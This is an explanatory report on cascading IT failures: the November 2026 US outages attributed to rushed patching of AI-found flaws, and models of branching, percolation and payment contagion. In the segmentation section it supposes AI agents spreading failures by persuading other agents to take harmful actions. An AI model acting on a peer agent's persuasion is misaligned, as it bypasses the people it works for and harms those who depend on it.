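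Engineers rerouted traffic and ended most of the disruption by 13:58, but a smaller number of connections continued to fail for almost six more hours. *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that engineers discovered at 16:15 that a device in Europe was still attracting traffic after the control system had sent it a command to stop. They could not reach the device to correct it, so they removed it from the network, and service returned to normal at 19:43.

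The word "amplified" was therefore misleading, since by Microsoft's later account the attack had ended an hour before customers lost service. Help Net Security's *Microsoft* (2024) added the new explanation two days after the outage but kept a headline based on the old one. Both explanations come from Microsoft, but the later one is more specific and identifies the configuration the company corrected.

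The outage is well-documented evidence that an automated defence can do harm after it has defeated a real attack. Microsoft says traffic stayed on the wrong path because of a power cut and a configuration error, and mentions no loop that increased the load, so the outage does not appear to have been a metastable failure. The fault lay in the return to normal, so tests of whether the defence could recognise and stop an attack would not have revealed it.

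Retries seem to have helped in this case. According to the preliminary review, customers whose programs did not retry failed connections were the most likely to suffer lingering errors, and Microsoft advised them to add retries with increasing delays. When only a few connections fail, a second attempt usually succeeds and adds little load. In the booking example, almost every attempt failed, so retrying tripled the load.

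### A model of defences that attackers can predict

A feedback loop can also involve the attacker, who can learn how defences respond and plan around them if they always respond in the same way. Curzel and Gribaudo (2026), in *From Protection to Fragility*, modelled this for an automated building with closely connected systems. They found that, under some conditions, closer coordination between the defences let an attacker take over the whole building sooner.

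Curzel and Gribaudo's model is a continuous-time Markov chain. In such a model, a system moves between a set of states, and each possible move has a rate, which is how often it happens on average. The next move depends only on the current state. In this chain, attacks degrade the building in steps and defences help it recover, but complete compromise is permanent. The rates determine how long the building is likely to last before it is completely compromised.

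A much simpler chain with invented numbers shows how better defences could shorten this time. Suppose the building has three states: normal, degraded and compromised. Attacks move it from normal to degraded at rate a, and defences return it to normal at rate r. While it is degraded, attackers can complete the takeover at rate c. Starting from normal, the expected time to compromise is

(a + r + c) / (a × c).

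Let a be 0.1 a day, r be 2 a day and c be 0.1 a day, so that an attack degrades the building about once every ten days and repairs usually take half a day. The expected time to compromise is 220 days. If coordination doubles the speed of recovery and changes nothing else, this rises to 420 days. But if the coordinated response is so regular that attackers know when to strike next, and c triples to 0.3, the expected time falls to about 147 days despite the faster recovery. In this example, coordination is worthwhile as long as c rises to less than about twice its original value, so the result depends on how much attackers gain from predictability.

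Curzel and Gribaudo attribute the effect in their own model to synchronisation between attack and defence. Disruptive effects and delays in switching between policies partly counteracted it, but often only after a long adjustment. They also calculated the distribution of times to compromise, because early failures may not show up in an average. In the simple chain, the chance of compromise within 30 days rises from about 13% to about 18% when the average time to compromise falls from 220 days to 147.

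The finding applies only to certain combinations of rates, so it does not imply that coordinated defences are usually worse. The building is simulated, and the model uses no field data on how quickly attackers learn how a defence responds. Learning is also awkward to represent in a Markov chain, because the next state depends only on the current one. An attacker who has watched a defence respond ten times should be more dangerous than one who has seen it once, but the model can reflect this only if the modeller adds states that record what the attacker has seen.

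## Rushed patching and the outages of November 2026

Defences can also act at the same time without coordination. In a synchronised change, many organisations alter critical systems at once in response to the same news, with no shared update or link between them. For example, after a dangerous software flaw becomes public, thousands of organisations begin work on their systems within days of each other.

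Suppose attackers start breaking into hospital pharmacy databases. Twelve unconnected hospitals, each with a different database program, all bring their next upgrade forward to the same weekend, and three of the upgrades fail. One fills a disk, one breaks a login page, and one takes longer than the night staff planned for. Each failure has its own cause, unlike in a common-mode failure or contagion, and they coincide only because the hospitals did the risky work at the same time. Withdrawing one upgrade would help one hospital at most, whereas spreading the work over several weekends would let neighbouring hospitals take each other's patients.

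Many officials and security specialists blamed rushed patches of this kind for some of the outages in the United States in November 2026. Between 12 and 17 November, separate failures disrupted Microsoft 365, air traffic, several banks, United Airlines, a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) and Apple's online services.

### More flaws and less time to fix them

AI models can now search large programs for security flaws much faster than people can. According to Tangermann's *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026), Anthropic reported earlier that year that its Claude Mythos model had found more than ten thousand flaws. Attackers have similar tools, so an organisation that learns of a flaw has reason to think others will soon find it too.

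The figures below come from a recount of the CVE catalogue (the public register of software flaws) and from the security firm VulnCheck, both reported in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Microsoft figures come from The Wall Street Journal, as reported in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
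|---|---|---|
| Flaws published from January to October | 39,638 | 89,849 |
| Flaws fixed in Microsoft's October update | about 170 | about 1,400 |
| Median time from a flaw's publication to its first use by attackers | 120 days | 80 days (first half of the year) |

The number of flaws catalogued for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. IBM counted a 578% rise up to September in flaws disclosed in Microsoft, Oracle, Chrome and Apache software. A VulnCheck researcher said AI was behind most of the increase, but the catalogue does not record how flaws were found, and IBM wrote that its data did not establish the cause.

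Estimates of attackers' speed differ partly because they measure different things. The security writer Nicole Perlroth put the mean time to exploitation at minus seven days, meaning attackers use a flaw, on average, a week before a fix exists. A mean can be negative while the median is 80 days if attackers used some flaws long before anyone published them. CrowdStrike found that 88% of attacks using public demonstration code came within 48 hours of its release. Defenders have to plan for these fast cases because they cannot know which flaws attackers will choose.

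The number of flaws that need urgent repair has grown much less than the total. The recount found little growth in those that attackers were already using or were very likely to use. An organisation that could reliably identify these flaws could patch them quickly and test the other fixes at its usual pace. But AI may make it easier to exploit flaws that once seemed too difficult to be worth the effort, and the old estimates of urgency would then be too low.

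Bank of America has hired 1,000 contractors to work with 3,000 of its own staff on patching flaws that Mythos exposed, according to a CNBC report cited by Forlini. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams do not always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit the known flaws.

### Microsoft, 12 November

A disruption to Microsoft 365, which provides email, documents and chat to offices, lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Most users could not open their mailboxes. The affected services included Microsoft Defender.

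Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the failure to a hidden Windows defect on the gateway servers of its email service. The defect existed only in that service's Windows configuration and made servers stop responding under heavy load. Three ordinary conditions produced that load: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the chat program Teams had moved to the email gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. As capacity fell, the service automatically redistributed traffic, which probably put more strain on the servers still working. Cloudflare's data centres failed in a similar way in 2013.

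Microsoft said in a preliminary report that gateway capacity fell by 14% and more than 80% of the affected servers became unresponsive, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). Losing 14% of capacity raises the load on the remaining servers by only about 16%, which a healthy system should survive.

The outage is linked to patching because the defect arrived with an update in July. Slashdot's headline calls the update a "fix", but many fixes have nothing to do with security. The update had also been in place for about four months, so the outage was not the immediate result of a patch that Microsoft rushed out in November. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft said the outage did not stem from AI.

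### The Federal Aviation Administration, 13 November

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time the next day, the network that connects US air traffic control became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports. The government stopped departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m. (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the halt as a precaution in *Nationwide Ground Stop*. The halt disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, according to CNA's *L3Harris blames router 'incompatibility' in US ground stop* (2026). The FAA counted 12,462 cancellations but cautioned that the halt did not directly cause all of them.

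The failure began at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was replacing old equipment. NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports the account that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress. A technician tried and failed to install the new device on 21 October. When the technician returned on 13 November, an unnoticed fault in the fibre-optic line kept the device from configuring itself properly. The technician forced the change through, and a flood of signals spread from a backup copper line.

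The FAA said the flood consisted of about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, enough to destabilise its ageing equipment. The network stabilised after L3Harris blocked El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. The repeated connection attempts suggest a feedback loop like those in metastable failures. But blocking the two sites removed the apparent source of the flood, so the recovery does not show whether the flood could have continued without its trigger.

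The parties disagree about who is to blame. L3Harris (2026) cited an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. According to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns the new device's maker, said the device had worked exactly as configured. Bedford blamed a bad installation and a bad configuration. This is compatible with HPE's account, since the device could have worked as configured even if the configuration was wrong. Bedford also acknowledged a design flaw that appeared only when three conditions occurred together.

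All three accounts concern the replacement of old equipment, and none attributes the failure to a security patch. Bedford called such replacements "ordinary course-of-business stuff", and the FAA had installed 68 similar devices without trouble. On the day of the failure, CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop* (2026) cited unnamed sources who blamed a network update that caused a reboot and a crash. The later accounts differ considerably from this, which is a reason to be cautious about the early explanations of the other outages.

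### The banks, 16 November

On Monday 16 November, customers of JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo had trouble accessing their money. Bank of America also had an outage that week. Chase cited a "technical issue". Tucker and Toropin (2026), in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*, reported that the problem at JPMorgan Chase had affected other parts of the financial system, so some of the trouble elsewhere may have spread from that bank.

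The evidence that patching caused the outages comes from a report in The Washington Sun, which Stanciuc describes. In it, three unnamed people said that bank executives and the NSA had privately blamed the outages on rushed fixes for flaws found by AI. The sources said the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed the systems. A congressional official told the newspaper that organisations were installing more patches at once than the system "was designed for".

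A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also told Forlini that badly implemented patches were linked to the bank and NSA outages. Warner's office was in a good position to know, but it may have heard this in the same private conversations that the newspaper's sources described, so the two reports may not be independent. Neither report identifies which patch failed at which bank. The size of Bank of America's patching team indicates how much work the bank had taken on, but not whether any of that work was connected to its outage.

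### The National Security Agency, 17 November

NSANet, the network NSA employees use to exchange classified information, went offline on Tuesday 17 November. The NSA said it had suffered "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and that its mission-critical capabilities still worked. The agency closed its Maryland headquarters, told staff they could return, and then blocked access again, according to Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures* (2026).

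This outage has the best evidence of a link to patching, because a named official made the link, as did Warner's office and the newspaper's sources. Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to patching flaws that AI had found. In testimony to Congress, he used the vaguer phrase "routine upgrades".

The official descriptions can be reconciled, since organisations often install security patches during routine scheduled maintenance. But "scheduled" and "routine" fit poorly with the claim that the NSA rushed the repair. The agency may have used a planned maintenance period to install far more patches than usual, though its statement does not include this detail.

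### Apple and United Airlines

Apple's App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare also failed on 17 November, after what the company called an internal update. The outage affected iCloud too. In its explanation, Apple did not say whether the update was a security patch, a new feature or a change of settings. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, blamed "a deluge of patches" for some of the recent outages, but did not say whether Apple's was one of them.

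An internal system outage at United Airlines delayed departing flights. Tucker and Toropin report that the airline resolved it, but they give no cause. Timing is the only reason to group it with the other outages, and a large airline can have a computer failure in any week.

### Bad implementation, a temporary peak or coincidence

Amit Shah, who runs the software company InstaLILY AI, called the outages "a failure of implementation". Shah said an AI tool finds a flaw within seconds but may not identify what else a repair will break, and the person who approves the patch sees only a recommendation. Jeff Collins, chief executive of the technology company WanAware, similarly told Forlini that machines now find flaws faster than people can test and deploy patches. If they are right, outages are likely to continue until organisations improve their records of which systems depend on which, or test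 faster.

Steinhauer rejects the word "failure" and expects the number of flaws to peak and then decline as organisations fix the underlying problems. On this view, the outages are an unavoidable part of necessary repairs. The figures do not yet show a decline. In October 2026 the catalogue gained 17,049 flaws, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Better models may also keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode expects the race to continue as models advance, according to Tangermann.

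Shah and Steinhauer disagree less than their language suggests. Both accept that patches caused some of the outages, and a temporary peak can still expose bad procedures. Their real disagreement is over whether organisations should rebuild those procedures or mainly get through the backlog.

Government officials said that the outages were unrelated. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence whatsoever" of a connection and that each event had its own cause, though he acknowledged that patching can briefly disrupt a system. Clayton told Congress that nothing indicated a relationship. These statements are good evidence against a single attack or a shared fault, but they do not rule out synchronised change, in which each failure has its own cause but occurs during work done under the same pressure to patch quickly.

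How surprising the cluster was depends on how often such outages normally happen. As an invented example, suppose the country averages one prominent outage a week and outages are independent. A week with six or more would then occur about once in 32 years, or about once every 14 months if the average were two. Now suppose the average is normally one, but alarming news triples the number of changes and hurried testing doubles the chance that each will fail. The average would rise to six, and more than half of such weeks would have at least six outages, even though no failure causes another.

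Attention also affects how many outages are counted. After the failures at Microsoft and the FAA, journalists had more reason to report a short outage at an airline, and *NSA Down* (Skinner and Miller, 2026) includes users' complaints about Gmail, Apple Pay and Marriott among the week's problems. A fair comparison would count outages of the same size in ordinary weeks.

The outages at Microsoft and the FAA have the most detailed public explanations but the weakest links to hurried security work. The claims about patching are strongest for the NSA and the banks, which have published far less. Rushed patches could plausibly have caused some of the week's outages, but the evidence does not support that explanation for all of them. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, offered the broader explanation that organisations were putting new technology "on top of really old computer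 systems". This fits the FAA's failure well and does not require a security flaw.

### What root-cause reports would settle

A useful outage report would explain why the operator made the change that day, as well as which component broke. Cloudflare did this for its December 2025 outage by tying the change to the React flaw. Similar detail from the banks, the NSA and Apple would help to distinguish outages caused by pressure to patch from those that coincided with it.

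| Detail in the report | Would suggest patching pressure | Would suggest coincidence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the change | It closed a recently discovered security hole | It replaced old equipment or added a feature |
| Date of the decision | The operator brought the work forward after news of a flaw | The operator had fixed the date months earlier |
| Testing | Staff shortened or skipped their usual tests | Staff ran the usual tests, which missed the fault |
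| Other work at the time | Many more changes than in a normal week | A normal number of changes |

One report could establish the cause of one outage, but investigators would need several to show that different organisations were making changes at the same time under the same pressure. They would also need to compare the weeks of the outages with weeks when patching was heavy but nothing prominent failed. Without this comparison, they could easily mistake ordinary maintenance for a cause, because large organisations are nearly always changing something.

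Reports could also help decide between Shah's explanation and Steinhauer's. If the failed patches broke systems that the approvers did not know were connected, better records would have helped. If staff knew the risks but ran out of time, a smaller backlog or more testing capacity would have helped more.

### How automated the patching was

AI tools found flaws and sometimes recommended repairs, but people generally made the decision to install them, so most of the patching behind these claims was not an automated response. None of the claims about the banks or the NSA describes software that installed a patch without human approval.

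Approval can still become a formality. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the 1,400 or so flaws in Microsoft's October update, the review would take about 233 hours, or nearly six working weeks. In practice, a customer approves a bundle of fixes and relies on the vendor's tests. Forlini asks whether AI tools overstated the importance of some flaws, or recommended so many changes that people approved them without proper checks. If they did, the tools would have set the pace and priorities of patching, even though people formally approved the changes.

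If patching were fully automated, staff time would no longer limit the number of changes. Suppose a team installs 100 patches a week and one in 500 causes an outage. It would have an outage about every five weeks. If software installed 1,000 patches a week with the same failure rate, there would be two outages a week. To keep outages at their old level, automated tests would have to reduce the failure rate to one in 5,000. Automating installation without improving the tests would therefore worsen the problem Collins describes.

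Automated patching would also bring the changes closer together. Suppose that 300 organisations need the same patch, which has a fault that takes a day to appear. If their staff install it over ten days, 30 organisations a day, most of them can learn of the first failures before installing it. If software installs it everywhere within an hour of release, all 300 will have the fault before anyone notices it, and they could all fail together in a common-mode failure. When the patches differ, organisations can learn little about their own patch from another's failure, but they may all be restarting systems in the same hour. A company that depends on one network carrier and keeps a second as a backup could then lose both.

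Automation could reduce these risks if it covered more than installation. Software could test each patch on a copy of the system, check which other services depend on that system, and remove the patch at the first sign of trouble. It could also work through a backlog that would take people months, fixing vulnerabilities before attackers exploited them. An operator would still have to enter dependencies that exist only in contracts or in employees' memories, such as a supplier that collects its orders from an old server every night.

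## Models of how failures spread and how large they grow

A faulty patch that software installs everywhere within an hour could halt work at a handful of organisations, at all 300 in the example, or at many more that depend on them. Large outages are too rare and varied for researchers to estimate the odds of each outcome from past records, so they use mathematical models. The simplest models treat common-mode failure and contagion separately.

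### Why more organisations do not dilute a shared risk

The earlier comparison can be extended to 1,000 organisations, each with a 1% chance of a wrongful shutdown on any day. The average is 10 shutdowns a day whether the errors are independent or come from a shared detector. If they are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 3, while a shared detector shuts down all 1,000 organisations on about one day in a hundred and none on the other days.

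Expected shortfall measures this difference. At a chosen level τ (between 0 and 1), it is the average outcome over the worst 1 − τ share of cases, so τ = 0.95 means the worst 5% of days. With independent errors, an average of about 17 organisations shut down on those days. With the shared detector, the worst 5% consists of the 1% of days when all 1,000 organisations shut down and another 4% when none do, so the expected shortfall is (0.01 × 1,000) / 0.05 = 200.

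If the group grows to 100,000 organisations, independent errors average out more, and the expected shortfall falls from 1.7% to about 1.07% of the group. With the shared detector it stays at 20%, because every organisation that joins also fails on the bad day.

Using several detectors helps, but the apparent benefit depends on the level. In this table, each detector serves an equal share of the 1,000 organisations and fails independently on 1% of days.

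| Number of detectors | Average shutdowns on the worst 5% of days | Average shutdowns on the worst 1% of days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 200 | 505 |
| 5 | 200 | 220 |
| 20 | 68 | 105 |
| 1,000 (one each) | 17 | 19 |

With up to five detectors, all the days with a fault fit within the worst 5%. Adding detectors makes those days milder but more frequent, so their contribution to the average stays the same. A regulator looking only at the middle column would see no reason to prefer five detectors to one, even though with five it is almost impossible for everyone to be down on the same day.

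Exposure can also be partly shared. Awiszus and colleagues describe the Cox process, in which incidents strike firms independently but at a rate that varies randomly with conditions common to them all. Suppose each organisation has its own detector, but heavy internet traffic makes all the detectors more prone to error. Each organisation's risk of a wrongful shutdown is 0.5% on nine days in ten and 5.5% on the other days. The average risk is still 1%, but the worst 5% of days average about 61 shutdowns, compared with 17 when the risk never varies.

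Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply this reasoning to AI agents built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many products adapt. Each agent suffers harm from its own independent faults, averaging μ, and harm of size M whenever a fault in the shared model strikes, which happens with probability p. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent approaches

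Mp / (1 − τ) + μ,

as long as p is no more than 1 − τ. The first term does not shrink, however many agents there are. With M = 1, p = 0.03, μ = 0.15 and τ = 0.95, this floor is 0.75, while the expected harm is only 0.18. A simulation with up to 2,048 agents settled at 0.752. The formula also gives the 20% in the detector example, where M is 1, p is 0.01 and μ is zero. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, likewise warn that safety failures in systems built on one foundation model may be correlated.

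Agents that use different models can still create a shared risk by responding to one another. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, each agent adds a fraction λ of its peers' average harm to its own, which multiplies the whole group's average harm by 1 / (1 − λ). A constant λ raises the level of harm but creates no new risk of an unusually bad day. That risk arises if agents follow their peers more closely in a crisis. In one example, where the agents have nothing else in common, λ rises from 0.1 to 0.6 on 3% of occasions, and the expected shortfall is 0.29 against an average harm of 0.17.

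The equivalent in cyber defence would be antivirus vendors copying one another's verdicts more readily during a major attack. Nobody has tested whether AI agents behave this way, and Nagaraj and Lee call the idea a conjecture. They cite an experiment in which language models followed their own information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for finance professionals, which suggests that λ is fairly low in calm conditions.

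### How one failure leads to others

The simplest model of contagion is a branching process. Each failure reaches n dependants and triggers each of them with probability q. The branching ratio, R = n × q, is the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. If R is below one, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R<sup>2</sup> + R<sup>3</sup> + … = 1 / (1 − R).

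With four dependants and a trigger probability of 0.2, R is 0.8 and the expected total is five failures. About 41% of first failures trigger no others, but the standard deviation of the total is about nine, so a cascade of several dozen failures is quite possible.

The expected total is very sensitive to q when R is close to one. Raising q from 0.2 to 0.24 brings R to 0.96 and increases the expected total from five to 25. Few organisations could tell these two cases apart, because they would need a precise estimate of the chance that their own response will set off a partner's.

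At q = 0.3, R is 1.2, and a cascade can keep growing for as long as it finds new dependants. It may still die out early by luck. Let u be the probability that a first failure starts a cascade that keeps growing. The cascade dies out only if none of the four dependants fails and starts a growing cascade of its own, so

1 − u = (1 − 0.3u)<sup>4</sup>.

The solution is about 0.40, so 40% of starts grow large and 60% die out. Three incidents in a row would die out about 22% of the time, so a short run of harmless incidents is weak evidence that a network is below the threshold.

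The model gives a rough threshold for wrong antivirus verdicts to cascade. Galloway and colleagues found that 17% of security vendors shared what they extracted from a test file. If each vendor that received a wrong verdict had a 17% chance of passing it on, R would exceed one once each sharing vendor reached six others. But the researchers submitted their files directly, and a vendor may treat a competitor's verdict differently.

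### What real networks change

The branching model assumes that every failure reaches new organisations, that each organisation has the same number of dependants, and that the dependants react independently of one another. Real networks violate all three assumptions, and the resulting errors can overstate or understate how far a failure spreads.

Dependants often overlap. Two failed suppliers may share a customer, which can fail only once, so a real cascade runs out of new customers to affect sooner than the model predicts. However, that customer may have a backup that covers the loss of one supplier but not both. Its chance of failing then depends on how many of its suppliers have already failed, which a fixed q cannot represent.

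Dependants may also react alike because they use the same product, so two networks with the same R can have quite different risks. Suppose all four dependants fail together with probability 0.3 and otherwise none fail. R is still 1.2, but only about 12% of initial failures grow into large cascades, instead of 40%. Each failure that does spread, however, causes four more.

Unequal numbers of links matter more. Suppose that 1,000 organisations are joined by links that can carry failure in either direction, and that q is 0.2. If each organisation has four links, a failure that arrives along one can leave along the other three, so R is 0.6. If instead 990 organisations have three links each and ten large providers have 103 each, the average is still four, but the providers hold about a quarter of all the link ends. About a quarter of the failures that travel along a link therefore arrive at a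 provider, which can pass them along 102 others. The average number of onward links per arriving failure is then 27.75, and R is 5.55. A survey that reported only the average number of links would not show this increase in risk.

Staff who notice a failure also intervene by telephoning a partner or switching off an automatic rule, so q falls as the cascade proceeds. This helps most when each step takes hours, as with many of the shared malware verdicts, and least when routers pass on a bad rule within seconds.

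### Thresholds and segmentation

Percolation theory studies when random links join most of a network into one connected piece. It applies to contagion because, if only the links that would transmit a failure are kept, a first failure reaches everything in its own piece. Nagaraj and Lee use a network with links placed at random, c per agent on average, each of which transmits with probability q. The branching ratio is then β = cq. Above β = 1, the largest piece contains a share S of the network that solves

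S = 1 − e<sup>−βS</sup>.

In this network, S is both the share of agents that a large cascade reaches and the chance that a randomly placed first failure starts one. A branching ratio of 1.2 gives an S of 31%, and 2 gives 80%. The 31% is lower than the 40% in the branching example because the number of links per agent varies at random, and some agents have none.

One remedy is segmentation, which divides the network into blocks that cannot infect each other. Nagaraj and Lee calculate that, with β = 2, the largest cascade from a single start falls from 80% of the network to 40% with two blocks, 20% with four and 5% with 16.

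They give a more optimistic result in their next chapter, where segmentation also divides the branching ratio, β, by the number of blocks. Four blocks would then reduce β from 2 to 0.5 and prevent large cascades. The earlier result assumes that agents keep as many links as before, all within their own block, while the new one assumes that links between blocks disappear without being replaced. Hospitals that replaced a lost national records service with regional ones would be closer to the earlier assumption, so the more cautious figure seems safer to use.

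Both results assume that the failure starts in one place. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an attacker who starts a failure in every block regains the full effect. A faulty update that reaches every block would do the same without any attacker.

Segmentation can also miss a second set of links. AI agents may spread failures through messages, when one persuades another to take a harmful action, as well as through shared credentials and tools. If the branching ratio is 0.8 for technical links and 0.4 for messages, each is below the threshold of 1, but together they make 1.2. This addition assumes that a persuaded agent can spread the failure through both kinds of link. If it can pass on only the message, the larger ratio determines whether the failure keeps growing, and the network in this example stays below the threshold. Automated defences have a similar second set of links in the shared lists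 and alerts they act on. A firewall between two companies does not stop a failure from spreading through a blocklist to which both subscribe.

### Networks that depend on each other

Some systems need each other to work. Power stations need communications for control, and communications equipment needs electricity. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) modelled two networks in which each node depends on exactly one node in the other network.

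The cascade starts when a random share of the nodes in network A fails, and the nodes in B that depend on them fail too. Both networks lose links and break into clusters. In the model, only nodes in the largest cluster keep working, so A's smaller clusters fail and take down their partners in B. B then breaks into smaller clusters, whose failure takes down more of A, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail.

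Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure and k the average number of links per node within each network. For two networks with random links, the share P that is still working at the end solves

P = p(1 − e<sup>−kP</sup>)<sup>2</sup>.

For a single network, the equation is the same without the square. The term in brackets is the chance that a node is connected to the main cluster, and it is squared for the coupled system because a node there must be connected in both networks. With four links per node, the equations give these results.

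| Nodes that fail at random | Still working in a single network | Still working in two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | none |
| 70% | 9% | none |

A single network declines gradually and stops working only when 75% of its nodes have failed. The coupled system works moderately well until almost 39% have failed and then collapses entirely. In general, the collapse comes when p falls below 2.4554 / k, compared with 1 / k for a single network. An operator watching the coupled system lose nodes would have little warning of the collapse.

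Highly connected nodes, or hubs, usually protect a single network against random failures, because few of them are hit and the others hold the network together. Buldyrev and colleagues found the opposite for interdependent networks, partly because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. In an earlier version of the paper, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) calculated that the cascade takes more steps the closer the initial damage is to the threshold. If each step takes minutes, operators could have time to act in the cases where a small repair would save the system.

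The 2010 paper illustrates the process with the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003. It uses the real locations of power stations and internet servers, but the researchers assumed the links between the two networks by connecting each server to the nearest power station. The map therefore shows how such a cascade could unfold and is not a reconstruction of the blackout.

Mutual dependence also appears in several of the outages described earlier. During Cloudflare's 2013 outage, engineers needed the network to reach the routers they had to repair. In November 2025, most Cloudflare customers could not reach the settings that would have let them avoid the failure, because the login check had failed too. Still, the model is too severe for most such cases. Staff telephoned the data centres in 2013, and an organisation with a backup does not lose a system every time its partner fails. A separate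 way to reach the equipment removes the mutual dependence that causes the sudden collapse.

### Failures that raise the rate of further failures

The models so far count how many systems fail but not when. In a self-exciting process, each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Let μ<sub>0</sub> be the rate of events that arise independently and η the average number of further events that each one directly triggers. If η is below one, the long-run rate is

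μ<sub>0</sub> / (1 − η).

In the hospital example, suppose ordinary false alarms lock 10 accounts an hour, and each lockout leads to an average of 0.8 more (η = 0.8) as nurses borrow colleagues' computers. The total then settles at 50 lockouts an hour. If η is 1 or above, the rate keeps rising until staff intervene or no unlocked accounts are left.

Staff cannot tell from the total alone why it has risen. The rate would double from 50 to 100 an hour if either the number of ordinary false alarms doubled or η rose from 0.8 to 0.9. In the first case they need a better detector, but in the second the detector is no worse than before and the system has moved halfway from where it was to losing control. The ratio is also hard to measure when it matters most. Nagaraj and Lee excluded their simulation results at η = 0.95 when checking the formula's accuracy because the event rates varied so much.

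Nagaraj and Lee also prove that detection and rollback cannot lower the floor for irreversible harm. Only preventing the action or exposing fewer agents to the shared fault can lower it. The proof assumes that nobody can detect the action before it is complete, which makes the conclusion almost unavoidable. Operators can reverse most automated defences by lifting the block or reconnecting the machine, so rollback is more useful here than the theorem might suggest, though it cannot undo the harm from an ambulance call or payment deadline missed in the meantime.

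All the monograph's parameters are illustrative. Its simulations closely match its formulas, which confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that real networks behave this way.

### A cyberattack on US bank payments

Banking is one of the few fields with records detailed enough to replace some of these assumptions with data. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) uses payment data from every day of 2018 in Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks. Fedwire carried about $2.8 trillion a day, and the five most active banks sent close to half of it.

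In their main scenario, a cyberattack stops one of these five banks from sending payments for a whole day. The other banks go on paying it as usual, and Fedwire credits its account whether or not its computers are working, so it drains their reserves. The researchers counted another bank as impaired if its reserves at the end of the day fell more than two standard deviations below their average for the previous 30 days.

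On average, the attack impaired 6% of the other institutions, but those institutions held about 38% of bank assets. In the published version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (2022), the average impairment is 31% of the network. Large banks mostly pay other large banks, so damage to one soon reaches the rest. The effect varied by region. In Ohio, where a few banks central to the network hold much of the market, the attack impaired an average of 53% of the banking sector.

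Changes to the scenario had very different effects.

- On the worst days for each bank, the damage was about 63% greater than on an average day.
- If other banks noticed the missing payments and held back their own, the share impaired rose by only about 1%. But the payments they withheld could exceed 2.5 times the daily output of the US economy.
- If a service provider with several large and medium-sized clients failed and all its clients stopped sending at once, an average of 60% of banks by assets became impaired.
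- If the attack lasted five days, the average shortfall grew from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion on the fifth.

The shared-provider result combines the two mechanisms, since a common fault stops the provider's clients and missing payments then spread the damage. Eisenbach and colleagues found that on 9% of days, the joint failure of some group of domestic banks, each with under $10 billion in assets, would have impaired at least one of the largest institutions.

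The scenario involves an attack, but the calculation assumes only that a bank cannot send payments. If an automated defence wrongly disconnected a large bank's payment servers for a day, incoming payments would build up in the bank's account in the same way. A mistaken disconnection would probably be shorter than an outage caused by an attack, because the bank could reverse it without rebuilding its data, so the full-day figures are more likely to overstate its effect.

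The study uses real payments and reserves, but its definition of impairment is a judgement. Banks normally stay within about half a standard deviation of their recent average, so a fall of two standard deviations would be unusual but might not stop a bank from operating. Regulators could also relax their requirements or lend the missing cash. Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The researchers could assess only about half of Fedwire's participants, which make about three quarters of the payments, and assumed that the rest would keep paying normally.

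### Setting rules for acceptable risk

A supervisor has to decide which networks are safe enough and what to do about the others. Svindland and Voß (2024), in *Decision-Making Frameworks for Network Resilience*, divide this decision into three parts: a set of acceptable networks, a set of permitted interventions, and a cost for each intervention. For an unacceptable network, the supervisor looks for the cheapest series of interventions that makes it acceptable. The supervisor could be a regulator, an insurer that imposes conditions on its customers, or an administrator who applies the method within one company.

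The main example is a network of German retail investment funds and the outside firms they outsource work to. A supervisor could limit how many funds each provider serves, how central the provider is to the network by some other measure, or how much damage a simulated outage causes. Each intervention is modelled as a change to the network. Blocking a connection deletes a link, a backup adds nodes and links, and diversification splits one provider into two that share its clients. Interventions may cost money or make the network less useful. If neither effect is known, the supervisor can count the interventions instead.

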